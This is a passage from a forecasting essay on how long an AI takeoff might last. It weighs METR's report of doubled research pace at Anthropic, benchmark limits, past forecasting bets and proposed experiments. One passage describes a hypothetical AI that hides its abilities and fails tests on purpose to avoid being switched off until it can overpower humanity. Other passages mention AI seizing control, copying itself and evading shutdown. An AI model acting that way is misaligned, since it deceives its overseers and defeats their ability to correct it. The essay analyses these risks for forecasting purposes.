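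Their 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 implies a view about duration. For example, an author who gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and TED-AI a 50% chance, must think TED-AI has a 71% chance of arriving by then if SAR does. Since SAR would probably arrive partway through the year, she expects the step between them to take months. But she may have expected that before she read METR's report, in which case only her dates have changed.

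The speed-up is also hard to measure. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* earlier, it estimated a speed-up only 17% as large as the scenario had predicted, as the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out. The project now estimates that the speed-up is months ahead of the scenario. AI may have improved that much in between, but we would also expect such a large change if nobody could measure the speed-up well.

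Paul Christiano proposed the economic test of takeoff speed in 2018 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) sees a high risk that AI will seize control from humans within three years, and a material risk within six to twelve months. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there is maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes him on the two developments that moved him most. These were AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and data from METR and Anthropic that he thinks are consistent with a doubled pace even after the effects of diminishing returns and compute shortages.

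Christiano mainly changed his mind about dates. He says his most obvious past error was expecting slower progress. But his new figure for superintelligence arriving within a year implies at least a one-in-three chance that takeoff at full speed would last less than a year, because full automation and everything after it would have to fit into that year. In 2018 he also put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, though he was measuring economic output, so we can't tell from the match whether his view of duration has changed. He says no quantitative model or comparable past event determines such numbers.

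Cotra's clearest new claim, which thezvi quotes, is that Anthropic seems to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is two years of progress in one. Neither this claim about the present nor her "naive" estimate of extreme superintelligence within a year isolates a change in how long she expects takeoff to last.

Dwarkesh Patel's argument covers both when AI takeoff will happen and how long it will last. In a video essay on 13 November, he said that AI would match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, and possibly in a couple of months (Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, quotes his reasons. Patel says that wherever AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within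 a few years. He thinks AI research is one of these fields. Once AI masters it, each automated researcher would do about fifty times as much work a week as a person, because it would work about ten times as fast and never stop for nights or weekends.

The effect of fifty times the labour depends on how well labour can replace chips. If labour were all that mattered, software progress would be about ten times as fast (with λ at 0.6, as before), and a doubling of efficiency that used to take 4.5 months would take about two weeks. If labour is a poor replacement for chips (ρ = −1), the same labour would less than double research output, and the doubling would still take three months. Patel's comparison with mathematics makes this problem easy to miss, because an AI can check a proof without training a new model. His case for an early SAR is therefore stronger than his case for a short takeoff.

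Some well-informed people also changed their minds. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and that METR's findings greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Tadepalli used public data to check whether Anthropic had merely been catching up with its rivals. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but the check convinced him it was right.

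These people's forecasts are not separate evidence for a short takeoff, because most of these people cite the same METR report and they influence each other. Mother Jones describes the field as a small world in which Christiano and Cotra, for example, are married.

### Doubts about the speed-up and its cause

Ord questions how much Anthropic's progress has accelerated. He points out that its Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he estimates from the scores that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If METR is right about AI's share of the speedup, AI contributed a factor of about 1.3 rather than 1.7.

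Shlegeris replies that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, and weren't the main reason for its conclusion. Rodriguez adds that, according to METR, the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Neither point settles the question for outsiders, who have to estimate how likely METR's staff would have been to reach the same judgement if the true figure were 1.4.

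Many readers complained about the redactions. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs much more concrete evidence. Smith thinks that deciding how much of METR's account to believe takes a lot of guesswork. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let legislators see the full version. The redactions don't make METR's conclusion less likely to be true, but they limit how much it can persuade someone who doesn't already trust METR.

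Naam cites a finding by Garicano and Imas that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which casts doubt on AI as the main cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic also spends money on staff, data and AI agents. If higher spending caused most of the recent acceleration, progress could slow again once Anthropic could no longer keep increasing its spending, and the acceleration would be little evidence of a strong feedback loop.

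### Benchmark tasks and real research

Naam mainly objects to extrapolating AI's performance on tests. In September, OpenAI published month-by-month data on how often its agents succeeded at research tasks of different lengths, and it added more detail in November. Google published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini Argon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used these figures to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, which was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for failures caused by vague or impossible requests or faulty tools.

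Forecasters who extrapolate from tests get much longer times. On METR's chart, the best model in early 2026 could do four-hour tasks at the same success rate. Time horizons in METR's sample doubled with about every five ECI points, and forecasters use that rule to estimate the horizons of newer models. Naam finds that these estimates are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's, or roughly nine hours and six hours. He calculates that the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* forecast are more than 100 times too long.

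Benchmark tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that make them easier for AI. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, takes several of these differences from METR's own paper. A program scores every task, no task involves other AI agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. He also notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's best-known chart requires success only half the time, which is weak evidence of reliability.

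Naam's 80% standard avoids Marcus's objection, but it makes the recent trend look worse than a lower standard would. By October, OpenAI's agents had doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours to 46%, a gain that an 80% horizon doesn't count. At a 50% standard, their horizon would be close to two hours instead of 16 minutes.

Part of the 33-fold gap also comes from whose time the researchers count. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field might finish the same task up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, the gap shrinks to about three at OpenAI and four at Google. That is close to the estimate in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which puts time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a half to a third of those on METR's tests. Redwood doubts that this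 gap is growing quickly, but it has reason to be humble because it badly misjudged how uneven AI's abilities would be. It had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tests, and now thinks the factor is around 20.

Even a 33-fold gap mainly affects the date of full automation. It amounts to about five doublings, or 22 months if AI's time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days. A forecaster who expected SAR in late 2027 and superintelligence eight months later, but had overlooked a gap of this size, should move both dates to 2029 or 2030 and keep them eight months apart. Naam himself points out that exponential growth soon makes up for a 100-fold difference.

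Naam's stronger argument is that OpenAI's 80% time horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict, so the gap between tests and real work is widening. If AI needs to handle a month of work, about 10,000 minutes, before it can take over research, the horizon has to grow from 16 minutes to that length. That takes a little over three years if it doubles every four months, and more than six if it doubles every eight. Slow growth would also be evidence against the premise that AI's help keeps increasing, because the models would be scoring higher on an index without becoming much more useful to the people who build them.

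Four months is a short period, though, and OpenAI's researchers were still learning which tasks to give their agents. AI also doesn't need to complete long tasks alone to speed up research, and at Anthropic it mainly assists people, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Researchers who hand over dozens of 16-minute jobs a day could work much faster even if their agents fail at most jobs that take a day. Naam's data are therefore compatible with METR's finding about the present and count mostly against the forecasts of what comes next.

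Readers who already doubted those forecasts were quick to use the charts. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania points to one of the charts to answer a critic who had extrapolated from METR's and Epoch AI's measures. Naam is more careful, and admits in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

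Messy work could lengthen takeoff as well as delay it. An AI might master research that has clear measures of success and still need years to surpass people at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. However, Rodriguez mentions evidence that tests don't always overstate AI's abilities. According to METR, progress on mathematical tests has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

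### Noah Smith's doubts about the debate

Smith published Naam's September article and calls himself agnostic about whether an explosion is coming. He thinks it depends on whether AI's skill at research grows quickly enough to make up for good ideas becoming scarcer, and that we can only wait and see. His bigger complaint is that the question may not matter much in practice. He argues that if an explosion is possible at all, halving the pace of AI progress would only postpone it, say from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037.

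This is a fair criticism of a policy that only delays the start of takeoff. But halving the pace of progress would also turn an eight-month takeoff into a sixteen-month one, which would matter a great deal to people trying to check each new model before it helps build the next. Smith expects safety research to fall behind immediately in an explosion, so he sees little value in the extra months. Whether he is right depends partly on how long takeoff would have lasted without the slowdown.

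Smith also doubts that anyone could tell an explosion from the progress already under way. He writes that in about three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no mathematician could, and that nobody calls this an intelligence explosion. Patel uses the same history to argue that an explosion is near. This history shows that AI can go through the whole human range in one field in about three years while people do most of the research. If full automation made progress ten times as fast, a similar gain would take about four months. That supports a takeoff of months only if AI would improve as quickly in fields without checkable answers as in mathematics, and Smith's example can't show that it would.

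### Mowshowitz and the size of an update

Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings should have surprised nobody. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying publicly that AI was speeding up their work, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He calls METR's work the "null METR report" because it matched both the charts and what the employees were saying. He made only minor changes to his own forecast, toward faster progress and fewer bottlenecks, and argues that anyone who made a major change had previously made a mistake.

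How much METR's report should move a reader depends on how much she already trusted the companies. Suppose Anna and Ben each start out thinking there is a 20% chance that AI has greatly sped up Anthropic's research. Anna thinks the company's staff would be sixteen times as likely to say so if it were true, so their statements raise her estimate to 80%. Ben thinks they would be equally likely to say it either way, so he stays at 20%. METR then confirms the claim, and both think METR would be four times as likely to do so if the claim were true. Ben rises 30 points to 50%, while Anna rises only 14 points to 94%. Her update should probably be smaller still, because METR used Anthropic's own data and she has already counted some of that evidence.

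Ben had reason to be cautious. Companies benefit when investors believe their products are improving quickly, and Anthropic had made bold predictions before, including that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction but explained why it was unlikely to come true. Someone who makes a large update after an independent group has looked at the evidence didn't necessarily reason badly before.

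The companies' statements were also less clear than Mowshowitz suggests. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Someone who fully trusted Anthropic's report would have expected less acceleration than METR found. Anthropic has since been more explicit. Rodriguez reports that, in the latest filing for its share sale, the company says it has crossed its threshold of two years' progress in one, based on both its current pace and the models it expects next. A company can face legal trouble for misleading investors, so even Ben should give the filing more weight than an employee's post.

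Trust can explain who was surprised, but not who now expects superintelligence soonest. Mowshowitz accepted the speed-up earlier than almost everyone who changed their mind in November, yet he gives SAR in 2027 a lower chance than the AI Futures Project does. In *AI #194*, he writes that there has been "too much updating", and that only part of it comes from people catching up with older evidence. He adds that a small change in how fast progress accelerates can dramatically change when something happens. He also tells readers to be ready for the world to look mostly normal when 2029 arrives.

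### From a doubled pace to a short takeoff

If AI gradually takes over research, its help will at some point double the pace of progress. That will likely happen before full automation, whether the takeoff that follows lasts eight months or eight years. Anthropic reaching this point is strong evidence that full automation is closer than most forecasters thought, but much weaker evidence about how long takeoff will last.

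However, a long takeoff caused by a severe shortage of chips does become less likely. If labour and chips have equal weight and ρ is −1, no amount of AI labour can more than double research output while the supply of chips follows its old trend. If software provides half of all progress, that doubling would raise the overall pace to at most 1.5 times its old level, which is below METR's estimate of 1.7. So if METR's estimate is right, chips don't limit research that severely. Such a shortage would still be consistent with Ord's lower reading of the scores, and a milder shortage that hardly affects research until AI labour has grown a hundredfold would be consistent with METR's estimate.

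A forecaster might start with even odds between a takeoff lasting months and one lasting years, and attribute a quarter of the "years" probability to a severe chip shortage. She gives METR's findings a 60% chance if takeoff will last months, 10% if there is a severe shortage, and 50% if takeoff will last years for some other reason. The findings then have a 40% chance overall under "years", so the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and her probability of "months" rises to 60%. Other reasonable inputs would change the ratio somewhat, but it is hard to get a large one without assuming that very few long takeoffs would begin with findings like these.

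The growth rate of AI's contribution is better evidence about the feedback loop than its level on any one date. When Lifland and colleagues required their simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 that November, their forecast for SAR moved later. The rise over those six months was slower than in most simulations that matched the November figure alone. Forecasters who focus on the headline that the pace has doubled may therefore conclude that the feedback loop is stronger than the rest of the evidence suggests.

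The forecasters who changed their forecasts have also said little about whether AI can replace the human judgement it now assists. At Anthropic, people still choose most of the important directions, and AI lets them try more of their ideas. This could double the pace of research even if AI's own ideas were mediocre. At SAR, AI's judgement is by definition good enough to replace that of the best human researchers, but it may not keep improving rapidly once there are no better researchers to learn from. The AI Futures Model makes an assumption about how quickly research taste improves, and METR's data can't test it because they come from research that people still direct.

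The distance to superintelligence gets even less attention. Christiano's evidence from mathematics shows how far AI has come in one field, and METR's shows how fast Anthropic is progressing. Neither measures how much software must improve to get from SAR to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly everything. METR would have found the same doubled pace in October whether getting there took five more doublings of software efficiency or twenty.

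## Tests that both sides could accept in advance

Forecasters decided what METR's report on Anthropic meant after reading it, when each was free to say how surprising a doubled pace was. If they had written down beforehand how likely such a finding would be in a takeoff lasting months and in one lasting years, anyone could have calculated how much each forecast should change.

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into the problem of judging evidence after the fact. Yudkowsky had read about EfficientZero, a program said to learn Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. He wrote that, if the claim was true, it struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of modern AI. Readers can't check that judgment unless Christiano had said in advance how unlikely he thought such a program was. Two weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had called another result "an iota of evidence" for Christiano,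 so he wasn't simply being partisan.

People also choose which events to talk about. If forty notable AI results come out in a year, and by chance five suggest unusually fast progress and five suggest unusually slow progress, each side can list five that support its view. When both sides agree on a test in advance, they can't pick the evidence later, and the probabilities they each gave the outcome determine the likelihood ratio.

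A test is useful only if the two sides assign different probabilities to its result and the result arrives before takeoff begins. A question that resolves in 2030 doesn't help someone who expects full automation in 2027 and superintelligence eight months later. Both sides also have to agree on the measure, who will apply it, and how to settle borderline cases, or the loser will dispute the result.

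A test that does all of this is hard to find. Rival models of takeoff predict nearly the same things until AI does much of the research, so the tests people can run early tend to be ones where both sides expect the same result.

### The search for a bet in 2021

Late in 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky spent many hours looking for predictions about AI that they disagreed on. Yudkowsky named three things he thought were more likely if Christiano was right: good programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model, and the world economy doubling over some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he thought a $10 trillion training run would come only after people had faced the main dangers of AI. Because both men gave low probabilities, they had little to bet on.

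Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about economic growth, but Yudkowsky would have had little chance to collect on a bet about it. Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky might win if, for example, the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. By then a takeoff would be under way. Christiano called the bet "kind of unsatisfying" because Yudkowsky could barely win before 2045 unless the world ended.

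Yudkowsky also doubted that economic output would reveal how capable AI had become, partly because of regulation and partly because an AI might hide its abilities. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could defeat humanity, and expects people to switch it off if they learn how close it is, its best strategy is to hide its abilities for a year. Economic growth would then look slower than expected until just before the disaster. The same concern applies to any test that an AI could fail on purpose.

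The two men also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction of his own, but they found no clean disagreement "that would resolve before the end of days".

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly six-problem contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave gold at least a 16% chance.

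Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard" (very fast) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He reasoned that such a win would suggest that progress depends more on how much engineering effort people put into a problem than on slow, smooth improvement as models get bigger. Going from 30% to 50% implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. By conservation of expected evidence, his probability of a hard takeoff should have fallen to about 28% if no AI had won gold.

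In July 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One commenter thought OpenAI's result didn't yet meet the conditions of Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet. Another thought it did, because Yudkowsky had originally referred to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. A prediction market on the question eventually resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result. Another commenter admitted they had lost track of which views about AI had led to the disagreement.

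Yudkowsky deserves only a little credit. He had given an AI win twice the probability that Christiano had, a likelihood ratio of 2 in Yudkowsky's favour as a forecaster. If no AI had won, the ratio would have been only 1.1 in Christiano's favour (92% divided by 84%). Christiano first suggested that observers who trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight after a win. He withdrew the suggestion after a commenter replied that a factor of 1.05 would be more reasonable, since neither man had thought about the question for long.

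Christiano was most confident that machines would struggle with the hardest and most unusual problems. A gold medal was also a poor test of this, because a program can win gold in a lucky year without solving those problems. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar competition went through the 2015 exam and thought a specialised program might have scored 35 of the 42 points without coming close to being able to solve the sixth problem. Christiano had said he would change his view less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems.

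The result is even weaker evidence about how long takeoff will last. Christiano warned at the outset that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Companies had invested little in theorem proving, so there was no trend to extrapolate, and a sudden advance there would reveal little about fields where many companies compete. The terms also ignored how the AI won, so a steadily improving general model would have counted just as much as a surprising breakthrough, even though Christiano expected steady improvement. The gold medals should move a forecaster today toward earlier timelines but barely change her estimate of takeoff duration.

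### AI revenue before explosive growth

Christiano later proposed a test that doesn't depend on a single contest. If takeoff is slow, he argued, general AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. If it is fast, they might earn anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, and he spread the probability evenly over the six factors of ten in between. Each time revenue passes another level without an explosion, some of the fast scenarios drop out:

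| Yearly revenue reached before explosive growth | Probability if takeoff is slow | Probability if takeoff is fast | Likelihood ratio for slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | about 100% | 67% | 1.5 |
| $100 billion | about 100% | 33% | 3 |
| $1 trillion | about 100% | 17% | 6 |

Christiano guessed that revenue would be around $1 billion in 2023 and concluded that people should already have moved somewhat toward expecting a slow takeoff. He complained that people who expect a fast takeoff, Yudkowsky in particular, weren't acknowledging this.

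A critic who expects a fast takeoff objected that Christiano had invented the probabilities in the third column. He said his belief in fast takeoff, like a belief in plate tectonics, implies nothing about AI revenue. He added that a billion-dollar AI industry had been a safe prediction for decades, because translation alone is worth about $60 billion a year and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s.

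Christiano replied that the critic's view implies that AI revenue will level off somewhere before anyone builds the kind of AI the critic had in mind. If AI earned tens of trillions of dollars before then, the world would already have changed gradually, and takeoff would have been slow. Christiano asked what principle would allow an impact of $1 trillion but rule out $10 trillion.

The critic's view implies a ceiling, but Christiano couldn't choose the critic's probabilities for him. If the critic gave AI a 95% chance of reaching $100 billion and a 50% chance of reaching $1 trillion, the likelihood ratios at those levels would be 1.05 and 2, much smaller than those in the table. The test would be fair once the critic stated his own probabilities.

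A revenue test would still be one-sided, because only an explosion that began while revenue was low could strongly support a fast takeoff, and that evidence would arrive too late to help anyone prepare. Christiano accepted this as unavoidable. Revenue is also mostly evidence about the years before AI takes over its own research. For example, AI could be earning $20 trillion a year by the time a company reaches SAR, and then become superintelligent within six months.

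### Looking for the questions that matter most

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed more systematic ways to find good tests. One is the conditional tree, which *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes as a simplified network of informative forecasting questions. An expert picks an event that might happen soon and estimates its probability. The expert then estimates the probability of the final outcome twice, assuming first that the event happens and then that it doesn't. If the two estimates differ a lot and the event is neither almost certain nor almost impossible, it is worth asking whether the event will happen. Experts can add further questions to each branch.

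One test could be whether an AI company's software progress keeps speeding up for a year while its supply of chips stays fixed. Suppose a forecaster gives that a 30% chance and currently puts 50% on a takeoff lasting months. She might raise her forecast to 80% if it happens and lower it to 37% if it doesn't, which is consistent with her current 50% once each outcome is weighted by its probability. She can skip a question that would move her only to 52% or 49%, even if it is widely discussed.

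The institute's study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalist forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of questions on a public forecasting site. The final outcome was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. One of the nearer events was whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, would double every two years between 2023 and 2030.

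In April and May 2023, the institute also tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100, and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were experts on AI or its risks. Two of the sceptics were also experts, and the other nine were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

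The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public had started giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments did not move the sceptics, but they would worry more if they saw such abilities demonstrated. The worried group would relax somewhat if several more years of progress passed without such abilities appearing. For the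 typical pair of opponents, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities are often discussed but were weak cruxes.

This project was about risk, not how long takeoff will last. Its participants could agree on an eight-month takeoff and still disagree about whether it would end in catastrophe. However, part of their disagreement resembled one about duration. Both groups thought AI would very probably exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (88% for the worried group and 90% for the sceptics). But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The institute lists the reason for the sceptics' long interval as a question for further research. The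 sceptics may expect AI to improve slowly after it reaches human level, or they may expect people to keep control of much smarter machines.

It isn't surprising that the best crux has a small effect. As the institute points out, if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Even a good experiment can leave the two sides far apart. Suppose Clara thinks there is an 80% chance that takeoff will last months, and Omar thinks there is a 20% chance. Both accept that an experiment has a 60% chance of success if takeoff will last months and a 15% chance if it will last years. Success would raise Clara's forecast to 94% and Omar's to 50%, leaving them 44 points apart. Failure would leave them more than 50 points apart.

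A test can completely close the gap between two sides' forecasts only if they agree on what each result would mean but disagree about which result to expect. Suppose Clara and Omar would both give a 75% chance that takeoff lasts months if the test succeeds, and a 15% chance if it fails. If Clara thinks success is 90% likely and Omar thinks it is 10% likely, Clara's current forecast is 69% and Omar's is 21%, but they will agree once they see the result. People looking for a test of takeoff duration should first ask each other what they would believe after each result.

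Scientists in other fields also rarely convert each other this way. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveys participants in such projects. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. Several said they had learnt when each side's theory holds. Learning this would be useful for takeoff too, since a shortage of chips might slow some kinds of research much more than others.

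### Forecasting the effect of automated research

METR (2025) used a similar method on a question much closer to takeoff duration. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, it asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast. This meant that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute, which Davidson's model also uses, would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. No single benchmark covers such different models, so a hypothetical panel of experts would use the models' relative economic value to judge how much they had improved.

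The forecasters also said how their answers would change if AI passed various tests:

| Condition | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrinks from 12 points to 2.5 when their forecasts are conditioned on AI's performance on month-long research projects, which makes such projects the most promising test tried on both groups so far. Neither group thought they would learn much from AI beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, since many forecasters already expected that by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

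Almost all of the change in forecasts on month-long projects came from the superforecasters. By conservation of expected evidence, their forecast should fall below 8% if AI keeps failing at such projects, while the experts would have little reason to change theirs. The two groups would therefore move closer together if AI succeeded and slightly further apart if it failed.

A threefold acceleration could also produce a takeoff shorter or longer than a year. If software efficiency currently doubles every 4.5 months and starts improving three times as fast, ten doublings take 15 months. But both groups thought the growth of computing power was unlikely to speed up much. If computing power and software each supply half of today's progress and only software speeds up, software progress would have to become five times as fast to triple the total, and ten doublings would then take nine months. To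 test duration, forecasters would need to ask about software separately, and about what happens after full automation instead of before 2029.

The two groups still disagreed widely about how faster progress would affect the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median probabilities were all below 0.5%, while the experts' were all above 18%. Assuming a tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. METR describes the results as only suggestive, because the groups were small and some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

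### Experiments on the deciding quantities

Sceptics in these studies said demonstrations would persuade them more than theoretical arguments would. Ho and Whitfill also recommend relying on demonstrations over theoretical arguments in the debate about a software intelligence explosion, and they propose several experiments.

A company could give its researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much each researcher improves the company's software. Ho and Whitfill currently guess how much these budgets matter from chips' share of research spending, which they put at about two thirds. If chips matter that much, a researcher with eight times the budget should progress about 2.3 times as fast (with λ at 0.6, as before). Their estimate of *r* for language models would then fall from 1.9 to about 0.6 when the supply of chips is fixed, which favours a takeoff lasting years. If the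 better-funded researchers progressed only 1.45 times as fast, *r* would fall only to about 1.3, which favours months if the first doubling is quick. No AI company has published the results of such a trial. The trial's result might change once AI labour becomes far more plentiful, as the conflicting estimates of how well labour replaces chips suggest.

In another experiment, researchers would find improvements on small models and measure how much of the benefit remains on large ones. The result would favour a takeoff lasting months if most of the benefit remains, and years if most of it disappears. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are a partial version of this test, and they favour a slower takeoff. Only companies that can afford a leading training run could do the full version.

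Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. Existing estimates rely on statistical analysis of published papers in which algorithms and data changed together. In a controlled experiment, researchers could train an old algorithm on new data and a new algorithm on old data, and compare both with the old algorithm on old data. If most of the gain came from data, Ho and Whitfill would put a lower probability on an explosion, since data could then become the bottleneck. But AI can also filter data, check answers and write new training problems, so even this result wouldn't rule out a takeoff of months.

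A cheaper approach is to look at who made past improvements. If they came mostly from the companies with the most chips, computing power was probably the main limit. If the same few researchers kept making them, talent was probably scarcer, and millions of equally talented AI researchers could greatly speed up progress. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, since the best researchers tend to join the companies with the most chips. Ho and Whitfill doubt that even the experiments would settle the question.

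Regular measurements inside companies would also help. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen, about half of them mainly for tracking how well people oversee AI research. Several of the others bear on takeoff:

- **Trials of people, AI and mixed teams.** Researchers give the same tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI, and compare the results. If AI alone does as well as the mixed teams, full automation is probably close. For duration, it matters more whether AI's lead keeps growing after it has passed the best people, which would favour months. METR and others have run related studies, but few on research as a whole.
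- **Computing power needed for a fixed result.** Companies track how much less computing power they need each year to reach the same score. Faster improvement favours months if staff and research chips are still growing at their old rates. Researchers have published estimates of this, and companies could often calculate better ones from data they already have.
- **Headcount.** Companies count their researchers and track how their performance varies. The count is one of the inputs to an estimate of *r*, and outsiders can already approximate it from public sources.
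- **Uses of computing power.** Companies classify how much goes to experiments, training, and running AI researchers. If progress accelerates as they move chips from experiments to AI researchers, labour is replacing chips well, which favours months. OpenAI has published one such figure, but nobody does so regularly.
- **Spending on computing power.** Companies report what fraction of their research budget it takes up. A rising fraction could mean that AI is replacing staff or that experiments are getting more expensive. The first favours an earlier start to takeoff and the second a longer one, so this measure isn't much use by itself.

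The paper suggests that companies could share sensitive measurements with auditors or governments in confidence, or publish them as industry-wide totals. This could partly solve the problem that redactions in METR's report posed for readers. Forecasters on both sides could agree in advance on a question for the auditor, such as whether software progress has sped up in each of the last four quarters without faster growth in research chips. The auditor could then publish a one-word answer.

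Some tests need no private data. In April 2026, METR separated the contributions of people and AI agents to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anyone can check who contributed what, so the measure would be hard to dispute. But the models are tiny, and rapid progress on them might not carry over to the largest ones.

### Observations to forecast now

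Before anyone knows the results, forecasters could estimate the probability of each observation below, first assuming takeoff lasts months and then assuming it lasts years. The last column shows whether the direction in which an observation should move forecasts comes from a source or is inferred here. The sources mostly discuss whether progress would accelerate, so applying their conclusions to duration is also an inference.

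| Observation | Direction | Why | Main confounder | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with randomly larger computing budgets progress only slightly faster | Months | Chips limit research less than many people think | Chips may matter more once AI labour is plentiful | Source: Ho and Whitfill |
| Improvements found on small models usually fail on the largest ones | Years | Research needs big experiments, so chips stay scarce | AI may learn to find improvements that don't depend on scale | Source: Ho and Whitfill |
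| Most past software progress came from better data | Years | AI researchers may run short of data | AI may be able to produce good data itself | Source: Ho and Whitfill |
| AI outperforms people on open-ended, month-long research projects | Slightly toward months | Sceptical forecasters would more than double their chance of a threefold acceleration | It is mainly evidence of an earlier start to takeoff | Source: METR |
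| AI earns trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive | Years on Christiano's economic test, almost neutral from SAR to superintelligence | AI has transformed the economy gradually | Regulation and slow adoption affect revenue | Source: Christiano; the neutral reading is an inference |
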